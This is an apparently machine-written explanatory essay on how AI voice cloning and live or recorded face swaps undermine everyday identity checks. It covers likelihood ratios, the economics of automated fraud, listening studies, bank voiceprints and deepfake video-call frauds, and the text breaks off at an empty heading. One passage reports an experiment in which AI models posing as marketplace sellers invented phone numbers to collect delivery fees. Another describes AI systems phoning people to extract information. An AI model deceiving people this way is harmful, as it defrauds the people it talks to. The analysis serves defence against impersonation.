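# When everyday identity checks will stop working against AI impersonation

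## What an identity check does, and what counts as failure

An identity check is any test someone uses to decide whether a person is who they claim to be. Most are so ordinary that people rarely think of them as checks. A mother recognizes her son's voice on the phone. A clerk sees the finance director's face on a video call and pays the invoice. A bank asks a customer for the name of their first school, and a cautious colleague calls back on the number in the staff directory.

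An impostor is a person, or an AI system run by a person, who claims someone else's identity. Until recently, an impostor needed a rare gift for mimicry to fool a relative by phone, and could not take on someone else's face in a live video call. People came to treat voices and faces as proof of identity without deciding to, and *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) traces this habit through several large frauds. Software can now produce a voice clone (synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person), a face swap (another person's face laid over the one in a recorded or live video) and fluent text in someone else's style. This badly weakens some identity checks and hardly affects others, depending on what each check relies on.

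### What the everyday checks rely on

The *Glossary* that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes with its digital identity guidelines lists three kinds of evidence: something you know, something you have and something you are. Everyday checks also use a fourth, the person's physical location.

| What the check relies on | Everyday forms | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| What a person is like | A familiar voice, a face on a video call, a way of writing | A convincing copy, built from recordings, pictures or old messages |
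| What a person knows | A question about shared history; a shared secret, meaning information agreed in advance, such as a family code word | The information itself, through research, theft or trickery |
| Which line or device a person controls | A callback (hanging up and ringing a number already known to be theirs); a message through a second channel, separate from the one the request came by; a cryptographic key, a secret number on a device that can prove its presence without revealing it | Control of the line or device |
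| Where a person's body is | Meeting face to face; a liveness check, which tests whether a camera is seeing a real person who is present now | A human being willing to turn up, or a fake good enough for the camera |

Real checks often mix these. Someone who calls back and recognises the voice that answers has tested both a phone line and a likeness, and nearly all the assurance may come from the phone line. Passing a check proves only what was tested, so a successful callback shows only that somebody is answering that phone.

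Signalling theory, which comes from economics and biology, explains why identity checks work. *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft from the MIT Media Lab, defines a reliable signal as one that is "beneficial to produce truthfully, yet prohibitively costly to produce falsely". *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) distinguishes signals that require the quality they indicate, such as lifting a 500-pound weight to show strength, from signals that rest on convention, such as the age on an online profile, which anyone can make up. Its most useful example falls between the two. A social network for high-school students asked newcomers the colour of the lockers on the third floor, which was easy for pupils and harder for outsiders. A correct answer didn't prove that someone was a pupil, but the question worked for as long as outsiders found it harder to answer.

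A voice used to be hard to fake, like lifting a heavy weight, because sounding like a particular woman more or less required being her. Cloning makes a voice easier to fake, which brings it closer to an age typed into a box. Donath anticipated this kind of change, writing that people with enough motivation can fake almost any signal, as they did with the winter tan once tanning beds arrived.

Some evidence of identity has always been weak, such as a phone number that nobody calls. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) had ten AI models play a marketplace seller who offers free furniture and pockets the delivery fee, and had the same models play the buyers. The wariest buyer would not pay without signs that the seller was a findable person, such as a name or a phone number, so some sellers made them up. One model, Kimi, invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid in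 all 16. The experiment allowed no phone calls, so the buyers could not check the numbers.

The gap can also close because genuine users have trouble passing a check. *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, a 2026 interview study of blind and low-vision people, describes participants who cannot use visual biometric checks and so depend on voice, which cloning threatens most. The study also describes a family that agreed on code words after older people in their circle received fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices.

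### How much a pass is worth

Genuine people sometimes fail a check and impostors sometimes pass it. The likelihood ratio puts both facts into one number:

likelihood ratio = how often the genuine person passes ÷ how often an impostor passes

At 1, the check tells you nothing. Bayes' rule, written in odds, turns the ratio into a judgment about the case at hand:

odds of genuine after a pass = odds of genuine before × likelihood ratio

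Suppose an accounts office receives urgent requests for money, and one in five is fake, so the odds that any given request is genuine are 4 to 1. Genuine callers pass the office's check 95% of the time, and impostors pass 5% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 5 = 19, raising them to 76 to 1, and the clerk can be 98.7% sure the caller is genuine. If impostors improve until they pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, raising them to 4.2 to 1, or about 81%. The clerk could already be 80% sure before the check, so a pass now provides almost no information, even though the familiar voice is just as reassuring.

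Forensic scientists use the same ratio to weigh voice recordings in court, and have long seen people misread it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, stress that it is not the probability that the known speaker made the recording. A ratio of 19 gives a 95% probability only if the odds were even before the comparison. They also point out that a resemblance is weak evidence when many other speakers share the feature. Researchers at Bell Laboratories recognized this by 1944, when they proposed collecting figures on how common each speech characteristic was.

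Voice cloning raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an impostor would sound like the real person. That probability used to depend on how often someone else happened to sound like her. An impostor with a clone sounds like her on purpose, so a matching voice is weaker evidence of identity even if her own voice hasn't changed.

### The impostor's sum

Whether impostors bother to try is a matter of money. An attempt pays when

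chance of success × amount gained > cost of the attempt

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, stresses that the gain must be averaged over all attempts, including failures, and that the cost must include finding suitable victims and turning access into spendable money. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, adds the penalty for getting caught. In his model, an impostor who faces an investigation has an expected payoff of *pv* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *e*, where *p* is the chance of passing, *v* the prize, *c* the penalty and *e* the effort. A criminal who phones from another country may treat *c* as close to zero, which leaves effort as the main deterrent.

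For a long time, weak secrets worked in identity checks because finding them out took effort for each victim. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to its cost, as with bulk spam. Attacks that take work on each victim, such as tailoring an email to one reader or researching where somebody went to high school, are not scalable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates this with pets. A dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than they are worth.

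Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, say that attackers used to choose between breadth and depth, and argue that language models let them have both. The measured costs support this argument. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an AI system that phoned study participants and tried to extract information from them, at an estimated cost of 50 cents to $1.16 per success. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of a fraudulent email personalised from social media at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. In Squire's marketplace experiment, running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

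In a second invented example, a human caller spends $20 per attempt and gains $2,000 per success, so the caller must succeed once in 100 tries to break even. An automated caller spends 39 cents a call, by the 2024 study's estimate, and needs only one success in about 5,000. If a check stops 999 impostors out of 1,000, the human caller loses money, but the automated caller still takes in about five times what it spends on calls.

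Those cents don't cover finding victims or cashing out. Herley thought cashing out was the bottleneck in bank fraud, because banks can reverse most transfers and thieves must recruit people to pass the money on. A model that talks well doesn't solve that problem, but it does remove the cost of conversation, which protected checks based on likeness and knowledge.

Fearon's model also shows that the share of fakes, one in five in the accounts office, depends on how much people check. If hardly anyone is an impostor, checking is wasted effort, so people stop and impostors return. Checking is worthwhile only when the share of impostors exceeds *d* ÷ *l*(1 − *p*), where *d* is the cost of checking, *l* is the loss from missing an impostor and 1 − *p* is the share of impostors the check catches. If a check takes $2 of someone's time, a missed fraud loses $2,000 and the check catches nine impostors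 in ten, it is worth running when more than about one request in 900 is fake. If it catches only one in ten, the threshold rises to one in 100, so people have less reason to run a check as it weakens. The model assumes that an investigation never mistakes a genuine person for a fake, which makes checking look more worthwhile than it would be if such mistakes occurred.

### Three stages of failure, and the false alarm

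A check is *beatable* once an impostor has passed it in a test or a documented case. It is *cheaply beatable* when ordinary criminals can pass it with little money or skill, and so can target many people. It is *uninformative* when passing barely changes the odds that the person is genuine, meaning the likelihood ratio is near 1.

One high-profile fraud shows that a check can be beaten, but we learn very little from it about the ratio, which depends on everyone who tries, and most of them may still be failing. Even a check that is easy to beat keeps some value while a good share of impostors don't make the effort.

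Hiring provides a measured example of a signal becoming less informative. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a freelancing platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job, and the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback from the employer fell by 52%. That fall doesn't directly measure the change in the likelihood ratio, and about half the correlation remained. But as the theory predicts, employers relied more on workers' past job records, which are harder to generate on request.

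The opposite error is a false alarm, in which someone judges a genuine person, voice or message to be fake. If the accounts office receives 100 requests, 80 genuine and 20 fake, the good check rejects 4 genuine callers and 19 impostors, so most alarms are correct. If impostors start passing 90% of the time, the check still rejects 4 genuine callers but only 2 impostors, so two in three alarms are false.

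A check can also weaken because suspicious people reject more genuine speakers. In the listening test in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), people caught fake speech almost as often as in 2021 but accepted only 64.1% of real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. They were about 2.2 times as likely to accept a real recording as a fake one, down from about 2.7 times.

### Whom the impostor copies, and whether the copy can answer

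Strangers are the easiest people to impersonate. If a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud team, the target has no memory of the voice to compare it with, so the voice only has to sound human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners could not distinguish human voices from AI voices that weren't modelled on a particular person. A public figure leaves hours of recordings for an impostor to copy, and the audience knows the voice only from broadcasts. The target has no private history with a celebrity to ask about, and usually no phone number to call.

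Copying someone the target knows well is harder, because the target may have decades of memory to draw on and the impostor may have only one short clip. Most experiments do not test this. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, but the study used brief recordings of unfamiliar voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also used unfamiliar voices, suggests that people's mental picture of a partner's or friend's voice is probably much more robust. However, there is some evidence against relying on this. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

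Recorded and live imitation also differ. For a voicemail or a video message, the impostor can make twenty versions and send the best one. On a live call, the imitation has to respond within a second or so to whatever the target says, including things no one could have prepared for. NIST defines a replay attack as the reuse of previously captured messages, and the standard defence is a fresh random challenge, to which an old recording won't contain the right response. Asking a caller something unexpected works the same way. It defeats a recording but does much less against software that composes its replies as it goes, which the automated phone calls of 2024 already used. An experiment with recorded clips therefore shows what listeners can hear, but not how well a live impostor would handle questions.

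Even a perfect identity check confirms only who someone is. It cannot detect that the person has been deceived or coerced; detecting that requires questions about the request itself. If a fraudster has convinced a finance director to request a transfer, she will ring the accounts office in her own voice, from her own phone, and pass every test in the table. So would a man reading out a message under threat. NIST's definition of phishing describes a similar weakness in computer systems, where the genuine user is lured to a counterfeit site and hands over information that lets someone else log in.

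## Recognising a voice

A mother who hears her son on the phone judges both that a person is speaking and that the person is her son. Until recently, she could make the first judgment without thinking, and the second was nearly always right. To fool her, a voice clone has to sound human and sound like her son. Most experiments test only one of these judgments, so a figure for how often clones fool people means little unless we know which judgment the listeners were asked to make.

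### How software copies a voice

Cloning begins with a recording of the target, perhaps a voicemail greeting or a video posted online. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) describe the next steps in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. A program called a speaker encoder reduces the recording to a list of numbers describing how the person sounds. The impostor then supplies the text to be spoken. A speech model, which has already learned from other speakers how written words become sounds, uses the text and the numbers to work out the acoustic features of the new sentence. Another component, the vocoder, turns those features into audio. The recording can be short because it only has to supply what is distinctive about the speaker, while the model supplies everything else about speech.

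A second method, voice conversion, starts from speech instead of text. The impostor talks, and the software separates the words and intonation from the sound of the impostor's voice. It then rebuilds the sentence in the target's voice.

The hard part of cloning a voice used to be getting enough recordings. For *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), Barnekow, Binder and colleagues cloned the voice of Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, from nearly 19 hours of speeches and interviews, and could hardly tell the result from the original. With two hours of material, about half the sentences were obviously artificial, and with one hour the clone was useless. Three years later, psychologists in London used a commercial service and about four minutes of recordings per speaker for *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Nadine Lavan, who co-led that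 work, said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that making the clones took minimal expertise and almost no money. Barrington and colleagues report that the magician who faked President Biden's voice for an automated call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024 earned $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

Voice clones still have typical weaknesses. Sun and colleagues explain that models trained to minimise average error drift towards the average speaker, so a clone can sound entirely human and still lose some of what makes a person distinctive. Accents can slip on rare words, and voice conversion copies the target's timbre but does not reliably copy their accent. Someone who has known the voice for decades might notice these errors, but a stranger could not.

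### What a live call adds

Every listening experiment described below used recorded clips, most of them short. On a live call, the impostor also has to keep up a conversation, and how hard that is depends on the method they use.

An automated caller working from text must wait for the target to finish, transcribe what she said, compose an answer and speak it. Each step adds delay, and if she cuts in, the software has to stop and start again. The automated calls of 2024 still held conversations with strangers well enough to extract information from them. With voice conversion, a human impostor listens and replies, so the timing, interruptions and emotion come naturally. But every call again requires a person's time, and the impostor's own accent and turns of phrase remain.

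Strong emotion is hard to synthesise well, since current systems mostly control expression through broad style settings. But emotion also makes listeners less critical. Barnekow and colleagues note that someone imitating a bad-tempered boss may meet less scepticism, because employees are not used to questioning that boss's instructions. Someone imitating a frightened relative has a similar advantage, because people don't expect a person in trouble to sound normal.

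Phone lines also make impostors harder to detect. A traditional line carries only sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, a much narrower range than listeners hear in the laboratory, and people can blame a bad connection for many oddities in a voice. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiments often named background noise as a clue, but the amount of noise in the clips made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

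The best evidence that conversation might help the listener comes from a small follow-up to those experiments, in which 30 people judged whether clips were real or artificial. Their median accuracy was 57% when the speaker read from a script, 77% when the speaker answered a question freely, and 83% when the clip contained both. Barrington and colleagues suggest drawing a suspicious caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The free answers tended to be longer, and the analysis could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. The cloned clips were also generated from transcripts of someone else's unscripted answers, whereas a human impostor using voice conversion would hesitate and backtrack like anyone else.

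### Whether it sounds like the person

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips, drawn from 220 speakers, to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not tell the listeners that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same person" every time when both clips were genuine and came from one speaker, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people chosen for their similar voices.

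These medians give a rough likelihood ratio for an answer of "same voice": about 9 against a human soundalike (100 ÷ 11), but 1.2 against a clone (100 ÷ 83). The clones did not convince everyone. While 59% of listeners answered "same" for every genuine pair, only 27% did so for every pair containing a clone. Still, a matching voice had lost most of its value as evidence, at least for listeners who had only a few seconds of the real speaker to compare it with.

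A mother listening for her child's voice has far more to go on than a stranger. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites a 37% recognition rate for a clone of a professor's voice, but this is weak evidence that familiarity hardly helps. The figure comes from the 2021 survey by Barnekow and colleagues, in which many of the 102 participants did not know the professor's voice.

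| Group in the 2021 survey | People | Fakes spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the professor in person | 14 | 63% |
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 55% |
| Colleagues and other faculty | 17 | 27% |
| Others, about two-thirds of whom did not know his voice | 52 | 27% |

The students' results suggest that knowing a voice helps, and that knowing it in person helps more, but the colleagues did no better than a group made up mostly of strangers. Barnekow et al. suspected that the students, who were younger and worked in computing, had better hearing and tried harder, and that some had replayed clips against instructions. The scoring also gave half weight to answers of "rather fake" and "rather real", which makes the percentages hard to compare with those from a plain real-or-fake test. The groups were too small for the survey to settle whether familiarity protects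 people.

Later work suggests that knowing the speaker may help listeners more than earlier findings implied. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes a study that recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then had 47 of them and 47 strangers rate the results. People rated a clone of their friend as less trustworthy than a real recording, or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The researchers suggest that cloning smooths accents and speaking styles towards what listeners generally prefer, which may make a clone somewhat less trustworthy to friends but somewhat more so to strangers.

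In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online creator and showed it to 65 of the creator's followers. In their comments, participants often recognised the voice and remarked on how it differed from the real one. However, they had just rated the creator from memory, and the character's stiff face gave them another reason to be critical.

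A phone call doesn't prompt the listener to compare voices. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in a mock scam. One member of each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's own number. The combination of voice and number was highly persuasive. Fourteen participants are too few to estimate how often such a scam would succeed, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. Taken with the rating studies, though, it suggests that people who know a speaker will often hear something slightly off when they are comparing voices, but may have no reason to compare during what looks like an ordinary call from a brother.

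### Whether it sounds human

With a stranger's voice, the only thing to judge is whether a person is speaking. Most listening studies test this.

In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played clips in English or Mandarin to 529 people. Those who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the genuine recordings. Hearing five labelled fakes beforehand helped only slightly. People did better when they heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence, picking the fake 86% of the time, but someone answering a phone call can't make that comparison.

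Better cloning made the task harder. In a separate test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners correctly identified 67.4% of real voices and 60.8% of clones. The London psychologists played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 listeners, who judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. A repeat a week later gave 72% and 70%. The researchers had removed breaths, noise and hesitations from all the clips, so the test may have hidden some of the clues that mark a voice as human on a real call. Barrington and colleagues found a hint of this in six clips that every listener judged correctly. All six were real and full of mouth clicks, background noise and "um".

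Impostors can write "um" into a script, however. For an experiment on scam calls, Bhatti and colleagues wrote four openings that included hesitations, and had AI voices and human speakers deliver each one once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners classified the resulting 16 clips with 37.5% accuracy, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with some confidence. They were relying on pauses, filler words and emotional tone, all of which the AI clips contained. The result is weak evidence, because only two people supplied the human recordings, and reading out somebody else's hesitations can make a speaker sound artificial.

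*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) also reports detection below chance, but for a different reason. Its 47 participants marked the parts of each clip that sounded artificial, and were scored on the share of the clip they marked correctly. Someone who heard one odd moment in a wholly synthetic clip and marked only that moment would score close to zero on that clip, despite having noticed the fake. Participants did rate real and synthetic speech differently on how mechanical or expressive it sounded, so they were picking up something that their markings did not capture.

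The largest study, by Müller and Choong, was an online game. Players heard one clip at a time, could replay it as often as they liked, and judged whether it was real or fake. Half the clips were real. The rest came from 138 speech systems, and the game more often chose systems that had fooled earlier players. After each judgment, the player saw the correct answer and a computer detector's verdict. In all, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments.

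An earlier run of the game, in 2021, had 472 players and 13 systems. Between that run and the later one, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Accuracy on fakes varied by system. Players caught about 75% to 77% of the fakes from some widely studied types of system, but only 65.9% from those that generate speech much as a chatbot generates text, and 61.3% from commercial services, which are the easiest for an ordinary criminal to use. Age and native language made little difference. Practice helped a little. Accuracy was 67% in a player's first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20.

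The table turns these results into likelihood ratios for the verdict "it sounds real".

| Test | Real voices accepted | Fakes accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game, reported by Müller and Choong | 72.7% | 27.1% | 2.7 |
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 67.8% | 27.0% | 2.5 |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64.1% | 28.8% | 2.2 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64.1% | 38.7% | 1.7 |
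| Barrington and colleagues | 67.4% | 39.2% | 1.7 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, first test | 62% | 58% | 1.07 |
| The same, repeat | 72% | 70% | 1.03 |

In the accounts office, where four requests in five are genuine, a likelihood ratio of 1.7 raises the clerk's confidence from 80% to about 87%, and a ratio of 1.07 barely changes it. So a human-sounding voice was already almost no help in ruling out the good commercial clones of late 2024, and speech synthesis has improved since.

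Laboratory listeners differ from people answering the phone in ways that can help or hinder them. They know that fakes are coming, which makes them more suspicious of everything. They also give the task their full attention, and Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool in daily life. The evidence on attention is mixed. In the cognitive-load experiment, 30 people judged real and cloned newsreaders while doing a light memory task, and they generally did no worse than without it. They did better when related news footage played alongside the voice. However, a memory task does not reproduce the stress of being told that your daughter has crashed the car.

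### Why doubting real voices is a failure too

Müller and Choong read the drop in accuracy on genuine speech as a "skepticism shift", in which people can still hear the flaws in synthetic speech but trust genuine speech less. It is hard to say how far this applies to people in general. The players were mostly young and had chosen to take part in a game about spotting fakes. The selection of clips favoured hard fakes, so 71.2% is not the players' accuracy on an ordinary mix. The fakes came from different systems in the two rounds, and the 2026 round drew its genuine clips from three collections, two of them built after the first game. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech and so has an interest in how convincing it seems. The judgments are public, so others can check the analysis.

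The London experiments suggest another explanation for the drop. Two tests used the same 40 real recordings, with 50 different listeners in each. Listeners judged 81% of the real recordings to be human when they heard them alongside less natural AI voices that copied nobody in particular, but only 62% when they heard them alongside good clones. That 19-point gap is more than twice the drop in the online game, even though both tests took place on the same day. Players in 2026 may have doubted real speech because the fakes were better, not because they started out more cynical than players in 2021.

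The result is much the same for the listener. About two-thirds of the fall in the likelihood ratio between the two rounds of the game came from players rejecting more real speech.

Suspicion does the most harm when fakes are rare. Suppose a thousand people receive calls from relatives, ten of the calls are fake, and everyone is as suspicious as the players in the game. They would catch seven of the ten fakes and wrongly accuse about 355 genuine callers. People are not that suspicious in ordinary life, but "be more sceptical of voices" is still poor advice on its own, because some would also hang up on relatives who really are in hospital. The public also loses when someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it was fake, an advantage that researchers, including Erscoi and Kinnunen, call the liar's dividend.

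### Software that listens for fakes

Automatic detectors look for traces of synthesis in the sound. The detector in the online game was right 94.5% of the time, against 68.7% for the players. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on systems that work like chatbots, which people also found hard, and to 84.7% on diffusion systems, which build speech by gradually removing noise. Müller and Choong warn that detectors generally perform poorly on systems they have not encountered before. Detectors therefore tend to be weakest just after a new and better cloning service appears, and impostors are free to switch to it.

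Detectors can also reject genuine speakers. Sun and colleagues cite a comparison in which people accepted real speech more often than several standard detectors did. When fakes are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. If a bank takes a million calls, a thousand of them from clones, a detector that is right 94.5% of the time on both cloned and genuine voices would catch 945 clones and wrongly flag about 55,000 customers. Only about one alarm in 59 would be correct. The bank could still use the detector to decide which callers should answer more questions, but not which to cut off.

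Households have less to gain from such tools for now. Barrington and colleagues note that most of them work only on saved recordings, not during a call, and that software able to monitor every call would raise privacy problems.

### Voiceprints at the bank

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. When a customer enrols, the bank records them speaking and stores a numerical summary of their voice, called a voiceprint. On later calls, the software makes a new summary and accepts the caller if the two are close enough. A cloning system generates speech to match a similar summary, so it is designed to reproduce nearly the same features the bank measures.

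Yang and colleagues object to the word "voiceprint" because it suggests a trace that only one person could have left, and a voice can now sound convincingly like someone without having come from them. They argue that, wherever synthesis is plausible, anyone assessing a recording should consider whether it comes from the same speaker, a different speaker or a synthetic copy. A voiceprint system that tests for only the first two is liable to classify a good clone as the same speaker.

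Cloned speech also makes automatic speaker recognition less accurate. In *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, researchers tested a system of the kind that forensic examiners use. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers at the same rate, rose from 6% with genuine recordings to 20% when one of the two recordings was a clone. That figure doesn't measure how many clones would get into bank accounts, which depends on how strict a threshold the bank sets. The researchers recommend running a deepfake detector before comparing voices, which makes the voiceprint dependent on the detector's ability to recognise the latest cloning system.

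Voiceprints have been beatable since at least February 2023, when the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his own voice to get through the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account. In March 2024 OpenAI, which had built its own voice-cloning system, called for phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts. A bank that keeps voice checks can still treat a mismatch as a reason to ask more questions, but even when the voice matches, it should require another proof of identity before moving any money.

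## Seeing a face on a live video call

A bank that stops trusting voices may ask to see its customers on video, and an employee who doubts an email from the boss may be reassured by seeing the boss on a call. Video seems like stronger evidence than a phone call because an impostor has to fake the face, voice and movements together. Software can now do this live, though it still handles some faces and movements poorly. In the best-known frauds, however, the impostors seem to have played recordings to victims who never tested whether the person on screen could respond.

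### How software fakes a face

In a live face swap, an operator sits in front of a webcam and talks. For each frame, the software finds the operator's face and marks the position of the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. A neural network draws the target's face with the operator's expression and head angle. The software then trims the new face, adjusts its colour to suit the light on the surrounding skin, and blends it into the picture. The lips move convincingly because they follow the operator's lips. The voice is still the operator's, so the operator also needs voice conversion to sound like the target.

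Face-swap systems differ in how many images of the target they need. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, tested one of each main type. The first needs a model trained on at least 5,000 varied images of the target, although ready-made models exist for dozens of celebrities. The second needs only one photograph, but its results look worse at high resolution. An attacker can therefore easily make a rough copy of an ordinary manager who has a few pictures online, but will find it hard to make a good one.

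Software can generate an entire talking figure from a soundtrack and a picture or video of the target. Because no operator is on camera, there is no join between a false face and a real head, and the impostor doesn't need a helper who looks like the target. But the software has to generate everything an operator would have done naturally, such as nodding, glancing away and reacting to a joke. On a live call it has the same delays as an automated phone caller, plus the time it takes to draw the video. An impostor can avoid these delays by making the video beforehand and playing it during the call.

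*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults that remain in live swaps: flicker, errors at the edge of the new face, a likeness that drifts when the head turns far to one side, and trouble with objects in front of the face. Side views are hard because most photographs show people from the front, so the network has to estimate the profile. Hands are hard because a simple system paints the new face over the fingers. Strong light from one side should shade the false face and the real neck consistently, but the software can only estimate that shading. Kohler and colleagues' single-photo system took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition video, which is slightly too slow for a live call, though a lower resolution would make it fast enough.

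Generated figures more often go wrong in lip sync and in how they respond to the other person. Both research teams also paired each operator with a target of the same gender and similar appearance, because a poor match spoils a swap. A gang can do the same by choosing who sits in front of the camera.

### Meetings that were recordings

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about confidential transactions from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee joined a group video call, where he saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. The episode lasted about a week. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters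 had used fake voices and images, and said they had not broken into its systems.

Kohler and colleagues, like many others, cite the case as an example of real-time fakery, but the police account contradicts this. Baron Chan, the senior officer who briefed reporters, said in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) that the fraudsters had made the videos in advance from public footage, and that the fakes held no dialogue with the victim. The fullest official account, the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, also describes a pre-recorded meeting with "no interaction". The fraudster gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The victim's recollection, in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving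 HK$200 million*, fits a recording too. He said the finance chief spent most of the call giving instructions and finished in a hurry. The same report mentions one-to-one video conferences, so a live fake at some other point remains possible, but the faked colleagues in the group meeting were almost certainly recordings.

The Arup case therefore provides little evidence on whether a live face swap can fool someone's colleagues, but it does show that a recording can pass for a meeting when the boss does all the talking and junior staff don't interrupt. An unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). Greig spent about 45 minutes making a live fake of himself with free software, but it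 was not very convincing.

The method has worked again since. In May 2024, according to the Hong Kong government, a fake finance chief spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with a trading company employee, who sent almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster played altered public footage there too. In 2026 a victim in Singapore joined a Zoom call that appeared to include the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and lost at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million). The fraudsters had him sign a non-disclosure agreement, and he discovered the fraud only when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, according to the Singapore Police Force (2026).

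The police later obtained footage of that call. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) points out that the speakers' lips did not match the words, that all the speech came from one account, and that the background was distorted, with the Zoom logo partly hidden. Near the end, the fake Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance. The fraudsters had evidently prepared that line for the victim, which made a recording look like a live response. A greeting by name therefore proves little, because an impostor can plan it. A sensible answer to a question the impostor could not foresee is much better evidence that somebody is there.

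Custom video of this sort costs very little compared with what criminals can steal with it. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) cites Europol, the EU's police agency, on criminals willing to pay $16,000 for a custom deepfake. (The article gives the Arup loss as HK$25 million, an eighth of the official figure, apparently because someone mistook US dollars for Hong Kong dollars.) At $16,000 per attempt, criminals attempting thefts the size of Arup's would break even if one attempt in 1,600 succeeded, not counting the cost of finding victims and moving the money.

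### Live swaps in real frauds

Criminals use live face swaps, mostly to pose as people who don't exist. Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) describes a ring that courted men online with AI-generated photographs of attractive women, then used real-time face swaps when the men asked for video calls. Police arrested 27 people in October 2024, and Lo, in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*, put the takings at HK$360 million. ETC Journal (2025) describes a second operation in January 2025, with 31 arrests and losses above HK$34 million. In May 2026 Thai police arrested six men accused of running romance scams with generated faces and staged video calls, though GhanaWeb's *Watch how six Nigerians were arrested over AI-powered romance scam* (2026) bases its account on a post on X.

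The men in Hong Kong had never met the women, so they could only check that the face on the call matched the photographs and seemed to belong to a living person. The ring controlled both the photographs and the face on the call. Organised gangs, at least, can already cheaply beat a video call between strangers who met online.

Documented live fakes of someone the victim knows are much rarer. Kohler and colleagues mention a caller who posed as a Ukrainian diplomat in a 2024 meeting with a US senator. Victims may not notice or report some of these fakes, but criminals also have less financial reason to make them. A gang can use one invented woman on hundreds of men, while a face swap of a company's finance director is useful only against that company, and a recording has often been enough to fool the victim.

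### What viewers notice

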